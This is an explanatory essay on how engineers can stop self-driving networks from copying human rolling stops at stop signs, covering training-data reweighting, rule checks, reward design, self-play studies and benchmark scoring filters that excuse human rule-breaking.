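Engineers can try to remove a rolling stop that a network copied from human drivers by changing the training data, overriding the network at stop signs or rewarding it for stopping. They then have to test whether the car comes to a full stop.

### Selecting and reweighting clips

One remedy is to make the rare full stops count for more in training. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips of empty all-way stops, 5 drivers stop fully and 995 roll through at 2 m/s. If each full stop has weight w and each roll has weight 1, full stops make up this share of the total:

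5w / (5w + 995)

The share reaches one half at w = 995/5 = 199 and 99% at w = 99 × 199 = 19,701. The effect on driving depends on how the car turns the network's output into an action.

| Weight of each full stop | Share of training weight | Squared-error prediction | Sampling | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Rolls at 1.99 m/s | Stops 0.5% of the time | Rolls |
| 199 | 50% | Rolls at 1 m/s | Stops half the time | Tie |
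| 19,701 | 99% | Creeps at 0.02 m/s | Stops 99% of the time | Stops |

A car that always takes the most likely action needs a weight only slightly above 199. The other two methods need far larger weights and still don't fully remove the habit.

The drawback is that a handful of drivers now determine how the car behaves at stop signs. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted clips that would give an equally precise average. It falls from 1,000 to about 20 at a weight of 199, and to about 5 at a weight of 19,701. If three of the five drivers happened to stop in the rain, the network may learn to stop when it rains. If one of them stopped halfway into the crosswalk, that mistake carries a fifth of the weight.

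Collecting more recordings helps here, although it doesn't help a network that weights every clip equally. If 0.5% of clips show a full stop, engineers would need to search about 200,000 clips to find 1,000 full stops, and a large fleet could easily supply that many. The true rate is probably higher. Barnwal and colleagues found full stops in 20% of clips without a crossing vehicle, and at that rate the two weights fall to 4 and 396.

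Engineers also need to know why each driver stopped. In the Omaha recordings, drivers affected by a crossing vehicle made about 60% of the full stops. A network trained on all full stops, heavily weighted, would get many more examples of waiting for traffic, and might still roll through when the road is clear. If p is the share of drivers who stop in a given situation, reweighting changes it to

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

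If p is zero, the result is zero for any w. The extra weight therefore has to go to full stops at empty intersections, and the labels have to record reliably whether anyone else was there.

Training a network on too narrow a selection of clips can make it drive worse overall. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo study, ranked recorded scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. A network trained to imitate human drivers in all the scenes crashed or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary test scenes. The rate was 3.64% after training on only the hardest 10% of scenes, but 6.85% after training on only the hardest 1%. The study did not test stop signs, but a training set made up mostly of full stops could plausibly have the same problem.

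Another option is to alter the demonstrations. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that adjusted how a simulated expert driver braked for pedestrians. Networks trained on the adjusted driving hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, even though the expert's collision rate stayed the same. Luo and colleagues raised the rate of full stops by training on demonstrations from a program that always stopped.

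Real recordings are harder to alter. If engineers replace a recorded rolling stop with a full stop, the camera images still show the car moving past the sign, so the engineers also have to generate images that match the full stop.

### A rule check on the network's plan

Engineers can instead leave the network as it is and put a separate program between its plan and the car's controls. At a stop sign, the program would:

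1. find any stop sign that applies to the car's lane, and the place where the car must stop;
2. check whether the car has already come to rest there;
3. if it hasn't, check whether the planned path brings it to rest in time;
4. if the path doesn't, replace it with one that brakes to a stop.

This needs no demonstrations of full stops.

PlusAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its self-driving software for trucks. A learned planner proposes several paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and "other fundamental constraints" before the truck follows one.

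Screening alone would not reliably prevent rolling stops, because every proposed path might be a roll. If a network assigns a full stop a probability of 0.5% and proposes 100 paths independently, the chance that at least one is a full stop is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The program therefore needs a braking path that does not come from the network.

The program also has to detect the sign early enough. To stop within distance d, a car travelling at speed v has to decelerate at v²/(2d). At 10 m/s (22 mph), that is a gentle 2 m/s² if the program detects the sign 25 metres before the line, and a hard 5 m/s² at 10 metres. At 5 metres it is 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

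Making the stop-sign detector more sensitive reduces missed signs but causes more false alarms. Suppose a car passes 1,000 intersections, 100 of which have a stop sign for its lane. If the detector misses 1% of the signs and wrongly reports one at 0.5% of the other intersections, the car runs one stop sign and makes four or five needless stops. The needless stops may be more dangerous, since they can happen on a main road where the driver behind has no reason to expect one. A map of stop signs would reduce both errors as long as it is kept up to date.

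The rule is also more complicated than "stop at stop signs". The place to stop depends on the road markings, and a junction with failed traffic lights counts as an all-way stop even without a stop sign. A police officer may wave the car through. A car that stopped second in a queue has to stop again at the line, but a car that has already stopped at the line should not stop again as it edges forward for a better view. Each case needs its own instruction, and the software has to recognise the case before it can apply the instruction.

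Yielding is even harder to write as a rule. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports finding no general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. A check can force the car to stop, but the network would probably still have to decide when to go. That leaves a serious danger, because a car can stop legally and then pull out in front of someone.

### Adding rewards to imitation

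Lu and colleagues also tested whether rewards could correct the weaknesses of imitation. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a network to maximise

E[Σ γᵗR] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected total reward R, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second term is behaviour cloning again, since π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to the human's action a in situation s. λ sets the weight given to imitation.

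The reward only penalised the network for coming within a metre of another vehicle, coming within a metre of the road's edge, or leaving the road. The researchers left the network to learn traffic rules by imitation.

After training on the hardest tenth of scenes, the method combining imitation with rewards failed 2.59% of the time on the hardest 1% of test scenes. The failure rate was 5.79% for plain cloning, 4.21% for a more sophisticated imitation method, and 4.33% for rewards alone. But the combined method drove more hesitantly, covering 88% of the distance human drivers did across all test scenes, compared with 98% for cloning.

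These results don't show whether the car broke fewer traffic laws, because a violation counted as a failure only if it ended in a collision or took the car off the road. A rolling stop at an empty intersection, for example, would not have counted. In a hand-sorted sample of 40 failures from the combined network, one was a collision after the car ran a red light. The better imitation method had two such collisions in 40 failures, but the difference is too small to mean much.

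To remove the habit, engineers would have to add a reward for stopping, and it would have to outweigh the imitation term. Let r be the reward for a full stop and p the probability that the network stops. With the 1,000 clips, and ignoring the other rewards, training maximises

rp + λ[0.005 ln p + 0.995 ln(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r/λ = 0.995/(1 − p) − 0.005/p

| Reward for stopping, as a multiple of λ | How often the network stops |
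|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1.98 | 50% |
| 99.5 | 99% |

A modest reward barely affects a strong habit. Engineers could also switch off the imitation term near stop lines, but the network would then lose its examples of how to brake smoothly.

How engineers scale the rule score and the imitation penalty can also cancel the benefit. Dagda and colleagues score each candidate action −1 for breaking a rule, +1 for satisfying it and 0 if the rule doesn't apply, then subtract a penalty for departing from the demonstration. Their training method rescales the rule scores and the penalties separately, so both have the same average and spread within a group of candidates.

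If a system like this learned from drivers who roll through stop signs, and gave the rescaled imitation and rule terms equal weight, every candidate that stops would gain as much for obeying the rule as it lost for departing from the demonstrations. Training would then favour neither stopping nor rolling. This problem would not have arisen in the original experiment if the simulated demonstrations mostly obeyed the rules. With recordings from ordinary motorists, the rule would need more weight than imitation.

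### Self-play without human driving

A network that trains without human demonstrations has no human habits to copy. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one at Apple, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. A single network controlled every road user in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 in each simulated world. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

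The network earned rewards for reaching its destination and driving steadily in its lane. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres and crossing stop lines illegally. The researchers randomly varied the size of most of these rewards and penalties for each simulated driver and gave the network the values for the vehicle it was controlling, so one network learned many driving styles. After training, engineers can set a cautious style, but lowering the red-light penalty makes the same network more likely to run red lights. A carmaker that offered these styles as driving profiles could bring back a bad habit without retraining the network.

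Rewards can also discourage a network from waiting. Gigaflow discounted future rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds, so waiting 10 seconds reduced the value of all the rewards the network could still earn by about 3%, and waiting a minute would have reduced it by 18%. The researchers capped red lights at 10 seconds in training so that the network would not gain reward by running them.

The same arithmetic applies to stop signs. A full stop that takes four extra seconds reduces the value of later rewards by about 1.3%. If those rewards are worth 10 points, the penalty for running the sign has to be more than about 0.13 points for stopping to score higher.

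Gigaflow's network almost never ran stop signs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with violation scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03 on three sets of routes. It is unclear whether a penalty for running stop signs produced this result. The paper's main text lists such a penalty, but the appendix that defines the rewards mentions only red lights.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* came out of an attempt at the University of Tartu in Estonia to reproduce Gigaflow's results. The team left out a stop-sign penalty because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common. Their networks' violation scores on the same three sets of routes ranged from 0.46 to 2.13.

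The comparison suggests that the penalty matters, but the systems also differed in other ways. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. If Gigaflow really had no penalty for stop signs, one of those differences must explain its better record.

In a second, more direct test at Tartu, researchers set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had right of way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The network was responding to the other vehicle and apparently ignoring the line.

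Even a rule that is in the reward can fail if engineers define it carelessly. The Tartu simulator penalised vehicles for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the network sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers reviewed. A stop-sign reward could have a similar loophole if it counted any standstill near the sign, because a car could collect it by stopping ten metres too early and then driving past the sign without stopping again.

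Some researchers add back a little human driving data so that the car fits in with other traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the first network's choices. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and it included no traffic rules.

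The researchers tested the resulting driver among replayed human traffic. It caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation method that used 52 days of recordings. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

This method could pass on a rolling stop, since the cloned network would pull the second network towards whatever the drivers did. But 30 minutes of driving is only about 200 nine-second clips, so one person could check them all in a day and replace any that showed a violation, which would be impossible with millions of clips.

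*SPACeR* (2025) rewards a self-play network for resembling a large model of human driving, so the network could pick up any habit that model has learned. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human trajectories and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own rewards.

| Work | Human driving used | Traffic rules in the reward | Effect on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Over 100,000 miles | None | Counted only if they caused a failure |
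| Tang and colleagues | Recordings from four cities | Speed limit | Better speed-limit score |
| Dagda and colleagues | None from public roads | Speed, following distance, priority for vulnerable road users | More rule checks passed |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | None | Red lights, possibly stop signs | Almost no stop-sign violations |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* | None | Red lights | Frequent stop-sign violations |
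| Cornelisse and colleagues | 30 minutes in the smallest successful version | None | Main tests covered collisions, not traffic law |

The clearest improvements came where the researchers put the rule itself into the reward. Fewer collisions are a benefit, but they don't show that a car has started to obey stop signs.

### Tests that excuse the habit

Engineers can miss a copied habit if their test treats human driving as correct. The second version of NAVSIM, the benchmark that cancels some penalties when the human driver broke the same rule, works this way. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define its score for each scene as

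score = (product of the penalty terms fₘ) × (Σ wₘfₘ / Σ wₘ)

The penalty terms cover collisions and basic rules such as obeying traffic lights. The second part is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. The benchmark adjusts each fₘ by a filter, which *CodeWAM* (2026) writes out in full:

- fₘ = 1 if the human driver scored 0 on that measure;
- fₘ = the network's own score otherwise.

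Cao and colleagues added the filter to avoid false penalties, including those caused by labeling errors in the data. They acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

The filter can make the lawful choice score worse. Suppose the recorded driver ran a red light. One network also runs it and makes full progress, while another stops and makes 60% of that progress. With the filter, both get 1 for obeying traffic lights. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16, so if everything else is perfect, the first network scores 1 and the second scores 14/16, or 0.875. Without the filter, the first would have scored zero.

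NAVSIM has no measure for stop signs, so a network loses no points for rolling through them. Adding a measure with the same filter would hardly help, because the filter would remove the penalty for rolling through in 995 of the 1,000 clips. A network that never stopped would average 99.5% on the new measure.

Published totals for the second version are not all directly comparable. According to *CausalDrive* (2026), the original code did not apply the filter when calculating the total. The developers later corrected this, so papers now report two kinds of total.

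The filter has also been used in training. Guo and colleagues studied a program that labels 16,384 possible paths in each of 103,288 NAVSIM scenes so that a network can learn which paths are good. When the human driver failed a measure, the program marked every path as passing it. In 10.9% of the scenes, this removed a difference between good and bad paths that training would otherwise have used.

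Most of these cases involved lane keeping, but in 2,156 scenes the program excused a failure at a traffic light. In 1,099 of those scenes, some possible paths obeyed the light and others didn't, and the labels no longer showed which were which. Some of the human "failures" may have been labelling errors, so these figures are not a count of drivers running red lights.

Guo and colleagues then briefly continued training an existing network with the original labels restored. In scenes where the filter had excused the human driver, the network's lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points, though its plans became less consistent from one moment to the next. Its overall score, calculated without the filter, did not clearly change.

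Other benchmarks differ on what counts as good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's scoring does not include red-light violations.

A better test for rolling stops would check whether the wheels came to rest before the line, regardless of what human drivers did. Testers should report results from empty intersections separately, because a network that stops only for traffic could otherwise appear to obey the sign. About 300 approaches without a violation would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails less than 1% of the time. Testers could also repeat the approaches in simulation with the sign removed, as the Tartu researchers did with stop lines. If the car behaves the same either way, it isn't responding to the sign.

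### The case against strict compliance

Some people argue that a car should drive as others expect, even if that means bending a rule. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may hit it when it stops. The same concern motivates much of the work on human-like driving. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions, and *SPACeR* makes a similar point about networks trained to maximize rewards without regard to how people drive.

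The simulations give some support for this. In one scene from Lu and colleagues, a car trained only on rewards slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. In the sample of failures they sorted by hand, another vehicle ran into the combined network's car in 15 of 40 cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the imitation method.

But the other vehicles in those tests were replaying recordings and could not brake in response, so the simulation exaggerates the danger of doing something unexpected. The cars being tested also had no reward for obeying traffic law, so the collisions show a risk in driving unusually rather than in driving lawfully.

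A rough calculation suggests that the risk from a full stop is small. Suppose two cars approach a stop sign at 2 m/s, and the first brakes at 2 m/s² and stops within a metre. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², travelling 3.4 metres in all. With a 3-metre gap, the second car stops with 0.6 metres to spare. With a 2-metre gap, it hits the first at about 4.5 mph. That might damage a bumper, but the second driver also has to stop at the sign and should be ready to brake. Engineers can reduce the risk further by making the car slow down earlier and more gradually.

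Braking suddenly on a main road for a sign that isn't there is far more dangerous, but that is a detection error, which a car with a rolling-stop habit could also make.

A full stop also makes it easier for drivers and pedestrians at the other corners of an all-way stop to tell whose turn it is, though the driver behind may prefer a rolling stop.

Full stops still cause delay and irritation. By the figures in the earlier worked example, a full stop takes about three seconds longer than a roll at 5.6 mph. California's rule sets no minimum time at rest, so engineers can keep the stop short when the way is clear. If customers still find it too slow, some will press the accelerator at every sign and roll through it themselves.

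Comparing rear-end crash rates for cars that always stop fully with those for human drivers at the same intersections would provide much better evidence than any of these simulations. If the cars that always stop were hit much more often, or at higher speeds, that would be a good reason to change how they approach the stop line. It would be a weaker reason to let them roll through, because a pedestrian in the crosswalk has less protection than a driver whose car is hit from behind.
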